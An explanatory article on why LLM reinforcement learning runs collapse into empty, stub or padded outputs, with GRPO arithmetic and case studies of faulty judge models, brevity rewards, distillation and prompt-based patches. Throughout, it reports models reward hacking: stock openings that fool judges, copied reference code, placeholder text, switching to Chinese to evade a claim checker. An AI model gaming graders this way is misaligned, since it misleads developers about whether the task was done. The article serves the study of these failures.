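# Patches for degenerate completions in language-model reinforcement learning, and what they cost

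## What is a degenerate completion, and how can training come to favour it?

In reinforcement learning, roughly speaking, a language model writes answers to a set of questions, a program or a second model grades them, and the training software adjusts the first model to make answers with good grades more likely. Developers use it late in training, when the model can already write fluent text, mostly to improve its mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check.

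A degenerate completion is an output that earns reward without attempting the task, such as an empty string, a stock opening phrase or a bare label. A model in training sometimes starts producing these because the grader has been giving them good marks. Practitioners usually respond with a patch, such as a minimum length, and leave the grader unchanged. Whether a patch can work depends on how an empty answer comes to earn more reward than a real attempt, which is mostly a matter of simple arithmetic.

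### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. The end-of-sequence (EOS) token marks the end of the output. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as an episode that ends when the software draws this token or the output reaches a maximum length. The software can draw the EOS token at the first position, which leaves the output empty.

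One finished output is a completion, or rollout. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, divides a training step into six stages:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the dataset.
2. Generate a group of completions for each prompt, and record the probability the model gave to each token it wrote.
3. Score every completion with a number, the reward. For a maths problem, a program may compare the final answer with an answer key and return 1 or 0.
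4. Turn the rewards into advantages by comparing each completion with the others for the same prompt.
5. Compute a loss that weights each token by the advantage of its completion, with a limit on how far one step can move any probability.
6. Update the model.

The updated model then generates the next batch of completions for training, so a pattern that becomes slightly more likely in one step appears more often in the next, where training can reinforce it again.

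Nobody shows the model a correct answer in this loop, so training can only raise the probability of outputs the model already produces occasionally. Verma trained for 156 steps on a task that the base model could never do, and the reward stayed at 0.000 throughout.

The problem starts in stage 3 with reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a flaw in how the grader computes it, without doing what the grader's designers wanted. A common flaw is the false positive, a wrong answer that the grader accepts. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that the training algorithm amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

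Some runs restrain the model with a KL penalty, which compares its token probabilities with those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training, and penalises the difference. Runs often omit this penalty. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source training tool, explains that the penalty is set to zero by default because several recent studies found it inessential.

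### One stub among eight attempts

The usual algorithm for stages 4 and 5 is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It computes the advantage of completion *i* from its reward r_i and the rewards of the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here "mean" is the group's average reward and "std" is its standard deviation. Every token of a completion receives the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

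Take a hard maths problem and a group of eight completions. Seven are honest attempts, several hundred tokens each, and all seven reach a wrong answer, so they earn 0. The eighth is a stub: the model drew the EOS token almost at once. The grader has a flaw and gives the stub a 1. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125. For rewards of 0 and 1, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, write the standard deviation as the square root of mean × (1 − mean), which comes to about 0.331. The stub's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each honest attempt gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gets +2.47 and −0.35, which changes nothing important.)

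Without the stub, all eight rewards would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from this prompt. Instead, it learns only to stop early.

Now suppose the problem is easier, so that some of the seven honest attempts succeed. The stub still earns its 1, but it has company:

| Honest attempts that succeed (of 7) | Advantage of the stub and of each success | Advantage of each honest failure |
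|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 7 | 0 | – |

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so on the hard problem the seven honest attempts together lose as much as the stub gains. On an easier problem, each correct attempt gains as much as the stub, and only the failed attempts lose. Training therefore favours a stub strongly on hard tasks, where it is the only completion with a positive advantage.

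The same pattern occurs with other kinds of hack. In *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, smaller models often copied the reference implementation instead of writing their own. *Kevin* attributes this to the models being too weak to produce correct code, so that only their hacked outputs earn reward and the normalisation then reinforces those outputs disproportionately. Moving to a stronger base model reduced the problem but didn't end it. Similarly, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that shortcuts on a logic benchmark with four levels of difficulty were concentrated in the medium and hard levels. Neither case involved empty outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for any kind of hack.

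The size of the update doesn't depend on the size of the reward either. If the seven honest attempts earned 0.50 each and the stub earned 0.51, dividing by the standard deviation would give the same +2.65 for the stub and −0.38 for each honest attempt. Training can therefore favour a stub with a low score, as long as it scores slightly higher than the other attempts. Hugging Face offers a setting that turns off the division, so the size of the update depends on the raw rewards.

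### Why the model finds stubs and repeats them

Training can only come to favour a stub if the model produces one, and models do so more readily than one might expect. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, searched for the single most probable output of several language models. For the base version of Meta's LLaMA-7B, which has no instruction training, that output was the empty string on 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure fell to 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained further on full responses, though for one of them the most probable output on another 46 prompts was a stock marker meaning "no output".

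This happens because the probability of a good long answer is split over its many possible wordings, which makes each one very improbable, while the probability of an empty answer all goes to the empty string. Most of the prompts on which base LLaMA preferred a non-empty output were factual questions with a single answer, which fits this account.

An empty output may be the most probable single output and still have such a tiny probability that ordinary sampling seldom produces it. But reinforcement learning draws many samples. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, generated 256 completions per training step, a modest number. At that rate, an output with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once every four steps.

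Once a stub has earned a reward, it is easy to reinforce. The model can repeat an empty output by producing one token, EOS at the first position, and that token receives the full advantage. A long solution is harder to repeat because the model has to get hundreds of tokens right again, many of which had little to do with the success.

The original GRPO loss adds to this by dividing each completion's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies the result as a bias: among completions with positive advantage, the shorter ones get larger updates. In the example above, an EOS token that makes up the whole stub would carry a weight of 2.65, while each token of a 400-token honest attempt would carry about −0.001. Newer versions of the loss divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which shrinks the ratio from about 2,800 to 7. They do not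 change its direction. (The same bias works the other way for failures. Dividing by length dilutes the penalty on a long wrong answer, and Samineni and colleagues argue that this, more than any improvement in reasoning, is why responses tend to grow during training.)

Still, training does not always come to exploit a flaw in the grader. Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems, using a grader that was correct except that it accepted any output containing a chosen word or phrase. They tried many phrases, and the outcome depended largely on how often the phrase appeared before training and on what they call its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs with the phrase would have had under a correct grader. Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse, the state in which most completions have become degenerate and performance on the task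 has fallen. Common phrases that went with right answers led to a plateau, and rare phrases that went with wrong answers mostly died out.

That last result is encouraging, but it probably depends on the model being able to do some of the task. The models in these experiments could already solve about 20% of the problems when training began. In the many groups where the rare phrase did not appear, correct answers gained probability, which made the phrase less likely. On a task where honest attempts never succeed, every completion in a group without a stub scores zero, so those groups give no learning signal and nothing lowers the stub's probability between its appearances.

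### Why a collapsed run tends to stay collapsed

Suppose the stub has spread, so that all eight completions for a prompt are stubs and the grader gives each a 1. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that a group with equal rewards contributes no gradient from the reward, whatever the reward's value. The model has stopped doing the task, but the reward from this group provides no gradient to correct it. Only a KL penalty, if the run has one, still acts on the group.

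With this grader, a stray honest attempt cannot start a recovery. In a group of seven stubs and one honest attempt that fails, each stub gets an advantage of +0.38 and the honest attempt gets −2.65. If the honest attempt succeeds, it earns a 1 like the stubs, and every advantage is zero. Honest attempts also become rare. If 99% of completions are stubs, about 92% of groups of eight contain only stubs.

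Repairing the grader halfway through is less of a rescue than it sounds. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a GRPO run as a contest between good outputs and bad ones, where p is the share of bad ones. With a perfect grader, that share falls at a rate proportional to

p^(3/2) × (1 − p)^(3/2)

The expression is largest when half the outputs are bad and shrinks towards zero at both ends. At p = 0.99 it is more than a hundred times smaller than at p = 0.5. This is an idealised case with only two kinds of output, but the same reasoning applies to real runs. If a model almost never writes an honest attempt, even a perfect grader has almost nothing to reward.

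The same analysis covers graders that make mistakes at random. Bad outputs become less common if the grader accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and more common if the reverse is true. A favourable difference measured before training may not last, because the rate of false acceptances depends on which wrong answers the model writes. For example, a grader that errs only on empty strings will seem accurate until the model starts writing them. In one of the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, where the grader accepted answers that were merely close, the rate of false acceptances rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 because the model had moved to the outputs the grader got wrong.

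A run in this state can be hard to recognise. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss curves and accuracy figures can look stable while updates have lost their effect. Hugging Face's tool logs the fraction of completions whose group had no spread in reward. This helps, but healthy runs also produce such groups, since all eight attempts may be right on an easy prompt or wrong on a very hard one. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run of a 32-billion-parameter model because 70% of its steps showed zero reward. The attempts in those groups were genuine failures, and the model was learning steadily from the rest. No spread combined with high reward and completions a few tokens long is more suspicious, but even then somebody should read a few of the completions.

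### Short answers that are not degenerate

Completions have to be read to tell whether they are degenerate, because length alone reveals very little. A model that answers "Oslo" when asked for the capital of Norway has fully answered the question in one word. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in models that assign rewards, uses the fact that many maths answers can also be cut to a minimal length and remain correct. It holds that a fair grader should give equally correct answers the same reward, whatever their length. By that standard, a grader should not treat a correct one-word answer like an empty string just because both are short.

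A single completion isn't enough to tell whether a bare label is degenerate. If the task is to answer yes or no, "Yes" may be a complete and correct answer, or it may come from a model that writes "Yes" to every prompt and is right half the time. To tell which, one has to compare completions across prompts and see whether the answer changes with the question.

Falling length during training is also weak evidence. The length bias in the original loss pushes a model to make its correct answers shorter. In the final run of *Kevin*, responses got shorter and then longer again while the reward climbed steadily.

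Degenerate output can also be long. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), completions continued with garbage after the answer and kept getting longer while the reward stayed flat. The models in *Kevin* eventually produced repetitive nonsense, and a KL penalty did not prevent this.

Length-based patches depend only on the number of tokens in a completion. They may block the EOS token for the first stretch of the output, leave short completions out of the update, or set their reward to zero. With a threshold of 20 tokens, such a patch treats "Oslo" the same way as an empty string but lets thirty tokens of filler through.

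## Which rewards have led models to answer with almost nothing?

In published runs, models have collapsed into very short outputs under at least five kinds of reward: a judge model's verdict, a match with the correct label, a bonus for brevity, a teacher model's token probabilities, and points for formatting. Some of the graders accepted wrong answers, but in other runs the grader measured exactly what its designers had specified, and an almost empty output still scored well.

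### Judge models that accept an opening line

A program can easily compare a number with an answer key, but free text is harder to check because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Developers therefore often give the question, a reference answer and the completion to a second language model, called the judge, which outputs yes or no. The reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind that collapsed. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model from Alibaba. Completions fell to fewer than 30 tokens, while the trained model's token probabilities moved sharply away from those of the reference model. The outputs had become stock phrases that introduce a worked solution, with no solution after them. The judge kept accepting them, although their true accuracy was zero because they contained no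 answer.

To see how common the weakness is, the team wrote ten outputs without content: stock openings in various languages, single punctuation marks and a blank space. They submitted each one as the answer to questions from five benchmarks. On average, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 66.8% of the time, Meta's LLaMA3-70B-Instruct 80.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 14.6%. But GPT-4o accepted one opening on 53.6% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

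Rates like these make a collapse almost inevitable once the model has found a good opening. On GSM8K and a set of competition problems, the 72B judge accepted the most successful opening 90.9% of the time. A model whose real attempts at a problem pass less often than that can raise its average reward by giving the opening instead. Developers seldom train a model on problems it already solves nine times in ten, so this will usually be true.

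Zhao and colleagues then trained a more robust judge. They took 160,000 graded examples that another group had used to train a specialised judge and added 20,000 responses, each cut to its first sentence and labelled "no". They checked that none of the added responses matched the ten test outputs. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the combined set accepted the test outputs 0.1% of the time. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.90, against 0.91 for the specialised judge, so it had not simply learned to reject everything.

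Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. The 7B model accepted 12.6% of the test outputs before any fine-tuning, and the specialised judge trained from it accepted 1.1%. The additional examples mainly helped with the worst cases, lowering the highest acceptance rate for any output on any benchmark from 11.5% to 2.9%. The test used only ten fixed outputs, whereas a model in training produces many thousands, and the team's automated search found further phrases that existing judges wrongly accepted.

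A simpler change was to leave the question out of the judge's prompt, so that it only compared the completion with the reference answer. For the 72B judge, this cut the average acceptance rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to 0.0%. On a benchmark of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72B judge but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B judge.

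### Rewards for the final label only

If the task has a fixed set of labels, a program can compare the model's label with the correct one, so a stock opening can't earn reward for a wrong label. But the reward depends only on the label, so the model can drop the rest of the completion without lowering its reward.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to decide whether content violates a policy. The models had to work through the policy in writing and then give a verdict. When only the right verdict was rewarded, the explanations shrank steadily from about 250 words to fewer than 50. By the end, the models wrote brief or empty remarks followed by "true" or "false". Performance on the task soon stopped improving, though it did not collapse.

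The measured rate of factual errors in the explanations fell at the same time. Liu and colleagues attribute this largely to the explanations getting shorter, which left fewer statements that a checker could find wrong.

They tried two additions to a reward for the right verdict and the right format. One paid for explanations within a target range of length. The other paid for good reasoning, according to a rubric that a judge model or human annotators applied. The results on one of their tasks, as F1 scores (which run from 0 to 1 and balance missed violations against false alarms), were:

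| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| The same plus length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| The same plus length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Rewarding length helped one model and made no difference to the other, while the rubric helped both. The confidence intervals are wide (0.41 to 0.58 for the first Qwen3-8B figure and 0.51 to 0.71 for the last), so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. A rubric that relies on a judge model may also bring back the weakness that Zhao's team found.

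*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Qwen3-8B read a research goal and two ideas, then predicted which idea would score better on a benchmark. It was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. A right prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could earn one further point for format, half a point for marking off a reasoning section and half for labelling its answer.

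Shortly before step 24,000, completions suddenly grew much longer and the reward dropped. Then the length fell to 9 tokens and stayed there, while the reward climbed back to about its earlier level. A likely explanation is that the long completions hit the 3,600-token limit before they reached an answer. Very short completions would then have been among the few that still scored well, and the normalisation would have favoured them strongly. The 9 tokens were just enough for the format markers and a prediction, and a correct prediction earned the full 4 points, the same as one that followed several pages of reasoning.

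Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking, but it was arguably a legitimate shortcut, because the model was still doing the task. In their tests, a pair counts as correct only if the model picks the better idea in both orders of presentation, so guessing gives 25%. Qwen3-8B scored 25.3% before training and 72.7% after this kind of run. A version that learned to write coherent reasoning first scored 71.4%. The comparison is relevant to the shortcut only if the team scored the model after its drop to 9 tokens. The best result, 77.1%, came from a model they had trained on ordinary labelled examples to output only the label, which is not reward hacking.

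The model from the collapsed run, which wrote no reasoning, showed some sign of relying on a superficial cue, the length of an idea's description. Writing out coherent reasoning did not noticeably reduce this dependence. On the hardest pairs, the model without reasoning was right 79.1% of the time when the better idea had the longer description and 59.2% when it had the shorter one. The version with coherent reasoning had a similar weakness, at 71.3% and 57.1%. Over the whole test set, the gap was between 12 and 13 points for both.

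The predictions look legitimate, and the hack concerns the explanations. The designers rewarded a reasoning section because they wanted reasoning, but the model earned the points with an empty one. This matters little to someone who only wants to rank ideas, but it gives no help to anyone who wants to know why an idea might work. The case for skipping the reasoning as a legitimate shortcut is weaker in content moderation, because the F1 score rose when training rewarded good reasoning, although the rubric may also have helped simply by giving the model more feedback.

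Mule's team first tried to prevent short completions by penalising those under 600 characters and raising the KL penalty tenfold from a very low level, but the model then repeated three or four sentences before its prediction. A short round of supervised training on example explanations before reinforcement learning worked better, and DAPO then kept the reasoning coherent. With another variant of GRPO, explanations still shrank and became superficial after the same preparation. For instance, the model preferred an idea as "more recent" when neither description mentioned a date. Accuracy was 71.4% in both cases, so it did not reflect the quality of the explanations.

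### Rewards that prefer brevity

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens on a trivial question, which is slow and expensive, so developers sometimes deliberately reward short outputs. But training can shorten outputs more than the developers intended.

ShorterBetter, a 2025 method, treats the length of the shortest correct completion in a group as ideal and penalises longer completions. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, reran it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model's thinking section was still shrinking after 600 steps and eventually reached 0 tokens, leaving only blank space between its opening and closing markers. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was stable for about the first 200 steps and then fell.

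This method failed even though its reward depends on correctness. The target length is the minimum over a group, so it falls whenever the model gets lucky with a short completion. On an easy problem, the model may often be right with hardly any thinking, which sets a very low target and reinforces skipping the thinking section. The model then carries this habit over to harder problems. This explanation is an inference from how the method works, but it fits the slow decline.

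ShorterBetter is useful if training stops early enough. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of finished models, the model trained with it scored 90.4% on MATH-500 using 1,086 tokens per answer, while the original model scored 91.8% using 4,053. On a harder competition set, the score fell further, from 53.3% to 43.3%, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 30.

Step Pruner counts paragraphs instead of tokens. A correct completion earns 1, and every completion loses 0.01 for each paragraph it has beyond the count in its group's correct completion with the fewest paragraphs. The software skips groups with no correct completion. A very short wrong answer therefore scores 0 at best, and a correct answer would need more than 100 extra paragraphs to score below 0.

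Step Pruner, which penalizes paragraphs, reached 92.0% on MATH-500 with 1,353 tokens, while a penalty on tokens gave 64.2% with 598. The comparison probably favors the paragraph penalty, because the token penalty was 0.001 per token, enough for a thousand tokens to cancel the reward for a correct answer. The paragraph penalty on the same text would usually have been far smaller. After a while, the model also started exploiting Step Pruner by merging several steps into one long paragraph, so Wu's team ended training once the total length stopped falling.

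Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, removed correctness from the reward altogether. For a completion of T tokens, with a limit of T_max, the reward was

R = −T / T_max

The best possible output is then the empty one, and nobody could call it an exploit of a hidden flaw. What the experiment shows is how training gets there. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, a limit of about 16,000 tokens and no KL penalty, the results on the same 30-problem competition set were:

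| Step | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,310 | 25.3% |
| 30 | 10,317 | 30.2% |
| 65 | 8,015 | 25.5% |
| 80 | 6,409 | 20.9% |
| 90 | 954 | 8.3% |
| 115 | 38 | 0.6% |
| 125 | 0 | 0.0% |

By step 65, the model had cut its output by 29% and was as accurate as before. By step 90, it had lost two thirds of its accuracy. Someone who checked the run every 50 steps could have seen accuracy fall from 27.7% at step 50 to 6.5% at step 100, with no warning in between.

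The speed may be partly due to GRPO's normalisation, which can make a gap of a few tokens between short completions count as much as a gap of thousands between long ones. The pressure to shorten therefore doesn't ease off as output length approaches zero.

Under a tighter limit of about 4,000 tokens, the same reward improved accuracy for a while. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 1.25% to 42.9%, mainly because the share of completions cut off by the limit fell from 98.3% to 47.1%. Then this run collapsed too. Among the four models Zhang and colleagues tested, those that were better at mathematics beforehand generally collapsed later.

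In one of two control runs, the loss gave every token equal weight, which removed the length bias of the original GRPO loss. Accuracy still rose to 38.75% at step 165 and then fell to 0% by step 180, so that bias is not necessary for this collapse. In the other run, the team shuffled the rewards among completions, so that a short output no longer earned more than a long one. This run also improved briefly and then collapsed. The reward therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Zhang's team do not blame it alone. Sustained training on an uninformative signal may be enough to ruin a model, whether or not it favors short outputs.

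### A teacher's token probabilities

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the completions and a stronger teacher model supplies the training signal. For each token the student wrote, the software computes

a = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

A positive value means that the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and training makes the student more likely to produce such tokens. The signal doesn't measure whether the final answer is right.

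Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a teacher of the same size that had already been through reinforcement learning. Late in training, the student's answers collapsed to a single safe introductory sentence. Its average signal kept rising while its accuracy fell.

This happens because the average depends on where the completion ends. Suppose the student writes a 10-token introduction with a signal of +0.2 per token, followed by 390 tokens of reasoning at −0.05 each. The average over the full completion is (2 − 19.5) / 400, or about −0.04. If the student stops after the introduction, the average is +0.2. Stopping early raises the average whenever the beginning of a completion has a higher average signal than the rest.

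This calculation leaves out the EOS token. A teacher that would have continued gives EOS a low probability at that point, and the resulting negative signal should discourage stopping. The shortcut increases the reward only if the gain on the introduction outweighs this signal, or if the software leaves EOS out of the average.

Averaging the signal over tokens can also reward overly long answers. If 400 tokens of bad reasoning have a total signal of −20, their average is −0.05. Adding 1,600 tokens of filler on which teacher and student agree raises the average to −0.01. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a student that had already been post-trained, completions grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy fell because the student no longer reached an answer.

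Wang and colleagues tried two ways of limiting extreme values. One clips the signal at fixed bounds, and the other replaces each value a with sign(a) × log(1 + |a|), which shrinks large values but keeps their order. With the 1.7B teacher, the average score over seven mathematics benchmarks was 28.1 for plain distillation, 28.6 with clipping and 30.4 with the logarithm. With the 4B teacher, the averages were 26.7, 28.1 and 26.8, respectively.

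The team reports that these changes eliminate the exploitation of length. A student that writes only introductions could not average 28.1, so the plain runs presumably contributed checkpoints from before their collapse, which may be why the benchmark gains are modest. Neither change removes the dependence on length. In the example above, every value is small, so the shortcut would earn as much reward with clipping as without it.

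### Small models and points for format

Small models often fail to produce a single correct answer in a group of sampled answers, so developers add easier rewards, such as points for the right format, to give the model something to learn from. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) studied how these rewards affect models with at most about a billion parameters.

Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K with groups of 16 completions and a limit of 200 tokens. In the standard setup, the model earned reward for a correct answer, for including a whole number, and for using the requested tags. In the run that the team presented in detail, completions shrank until they contained little besides digits. Across the collapses the team observed, some outputs were only about 10 tokens long. As the length fell, the reward for whole numbers rose sharply and answers became less accurate.

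When the team added a reward based on length, the same model soon wrote the maximum number of tokens instead, and none of its rewards improved.

Averaged over three random seeds, the standard setup ended at 27.5% on GSM8K, almost the same as the untrained model's 27.8%, but with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The setup with a length reward averaged 29.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The standard setup's wider spread suggests that some seeds did much worse than others, which the average hides, so one run is weak evidence about whether a reward is safe.

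The base model also matters. With the same standard rewards, Llama3.2-1B rose from 26.3% to 36.2%, while Falcon3-1B fell from 32.9% to 10.9%. Falcon quickly learned to collect the format points but made no progress on correctness. On a harder dataset, the team dropped the points for whole numbers because answers could take other forms, and the standard setup did not collapse into short outputs. This fits the idea that those points caused the collapse, though the dataset had also changed.

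Le and colleagues propose a reward based on a memory of earlier completions. The software turns each completion into a vector, looks up similar questions from earlier in training, and rewards completions that are close to the average of past successes and far from past failures. With both the success and failure terms, the 0.5B model ended at 33.7% on GSM8K, and none of the runs collapsed. With only the success term, completions sometimes still ran to the maximum length.

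### What the runs have in common

In each run, the model could earn about as much with a small part of the output as with all of it, or more. The runs differ in whether the reward depended on correctness and in whether the missing text mattered for the task:

| Run | Did correctness enter the reward? | Output after the collapse | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes, through a faulty judge | Under 30 tokens | No answers left |
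| Content moderation (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Explanation under 50 words | Stopped improving |
| Research forecasting (Mule and colleagues) | Yes | 9 tokens | Apparently intact |
| ShorterBetter (Wu and colleagues) | Yes | No thinking section | Declined |
| Pure length penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | No | Empty | Fell to 0% |
| Distillation (Wang and colleagues) | No | A short introduction | Fell |
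| Small model on GSM8K (Le and colleagues) | Yes, alongside format points | Mostly digits | Correctness suffered |

Including correctness in the reward did not prevent a collapse, although it probably limited the damage in the forecasting and moderation runs, where the model still had to get the label right. Most of these runs also had little or no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. The moderation and pure-length runs used none, and the forecasting run used a coefficient of 0.00001. A stronger penalty might have slowed the collapse, but these experiments don't test that.

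A minimum length of 20 tokens would catch the empty outputs, the 9-token forecasts and the shortest strings of digits. It would miss a 40-word moderation verdict, the distillation and GSM8K runs that grew to the maximum length, and perhaps some of the stock openings. Raising the minimum doesn't necessarily help, since the forecasting model met a 600-character minimum by repeating itself.

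## Does an instruction in the prompt stop the collapse?

The easiest patch is to add an instruction to the training prompt, such as "give a complete answer". This can delay a collapse, but it doesn't remove the cause, because the grader still rewards any stub that appears. An instruction may be enough if the model follows it so reliably that stubs hardly ever appear during the run. In some experiments with other hacks, instructions made things worse.

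### What an instruction changes

An instruction can make the EOS token less likely at the first position and a worked answer more likely, because the model's token probabilities depend on the prompt. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) describes the constraints in a prompt as the boundaries of what a model explores during training. But the instruction doesn't change the reward unless the grader checks whether the completion follows it. All completions in a group also share one prompt, so the instruction doesn't change how GRPO compares them. A single stub among seven failed attempts still gets an advantage of +2.65.

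Suppose that 4% of completions are stubs when training begins and that an instruction cuts this to 0.4%. If f is the frequency of stubs, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^8

This falls from about 28% to about 3%, which sounds like a large improvement. But each training step covers many groups. With 32 prompts per step, the chances are:

| Stubs at the start | At least one in a group of 8 | At least one in a step of 32 groups |
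|---|---|---|
| 4% | 28% | nearly 100% |
| 0.4% | 3% | 64% |
| 0.04% | 0.3% | 10% |

Even a hundredfold reduction would still give the grader a stub about once every ten steps, and many runs last for hundreds.

When the model can't solve a problem, it still learns nothing from groups without stubs. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the chance that a GRPO group provides no signal as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a completion earns the reward (here the frequency of stubs) and G is the group size. The instruction raises the share of groups with no signal from 72% to 97%, and the other 3% reinforce the stub.

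An instruction helps more if it makes the model better at the task, for instance by getting it to write out its reasoning. When genuine attempts also succeed, a stub has less of an advantage over them.

How much time a lower starting frequency buys depends on how fast training amplifies a rare output. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that provides training infrastructure, measured this with a planted hack. The team asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded stories that contained a chosen word:

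| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories did |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Interpolating between these figures gives a delay of about 30 steps for a cut from 4% to 0.4%. This estimate is rough because a frequency of 0.16% would be one occurrence in 640 stories, and the words also differ in how well they suit a forest story. But the experiment suggests that rarity mostly delays a hack.

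It is also hard to confirm beforehand that an instruction has made stubs rare enough. If a developer samples 256 completions and finds no stub, the true frequency could still be about 1%.

### Prompts that already asked for more

No published experiment seems to compare the same run with and without an instruction against empty or very short answers. The closest evidence comes from runs where the prompt already called for more than a very short answer. In *LIFT* (2026), for example, one prompt called for a whole chapter, but short degenerate outputs still earned full reward because the grader didn't check whether they answered the question.

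Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained models to make yes-or-no judgements for Netflix, such as whether a user's query violates guidelines on sensitive content. Throughout training, the prompt told the model to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another, but the reward depended only on the answer. On the sensitive-content task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's output still shrank from about 300 tokens to about 170 during GRPO training, and its F1 score fell from 0.805 to 0.749.

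A prompt can even contain the stub that the model learns to write. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models to reason between tags and then produce a final answer from several candidate solutions. Responses quickly got shorter, and the model often just copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions. This probably did little harm, because a version trained without any reasoning was only slightly less accurate.

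In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model that was supposed to propose research ideas learned to write only placeholders, such as "your detailed explanation here" and "your answer here". The judge model had the abstract of the real paper for reference, so it filled in the missing idea itself and gave full reward. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data) and was close to 1.0 by the eleventh. The team found the problem by reading completions with full reward, and fixed it by changing the judge.

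Instructions have worked in two related cases, although in one of them software also enforced the instruction. *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction* (2026) describes a model that must move down a hierarchy of medical codes before it answers. In early GRPO runs, the model learned to stop immediately to avoid negative reward. The software now takes the first step for it. If the model still answers too early, the software rejects the answer and inserts a message telling the model to continue. The model therefore can't collect a partial reward by ending the attempt early, which probably matters more than the wording of the message.

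In the other case, nothing enforced the instruction this way. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical questions using a search tool. Part of the reward came from GPT-4o-mini, which checked each claim in the answer against the retrieved evidence. Answers soon shrank from an average of 394 characters to 130, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer for the evidence to contradict. The team responded by adding a penalty to the reward.

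After several more changes to the setup, the model began writing many of its answers in Chinese (64.4% in testing). Ji and colleagues think this helped it avoid contradictions, because the checker's prompt was designed for English. When they added "Always respond in English" to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each question) and retrained the model from scratch, the Chinese answers disappeared.

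This is the best evidence that an instruction alone can stop a hack, though it comes from a single run. A likely reason is that the model almost always follows instructions about language, so training had hardly any Chinese answers to reinforce. A request for a complete answer is vaguer. Models also often miss the length requested in a prompt, which is why *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) put a length target into the reward.

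### Instructions against other hacks

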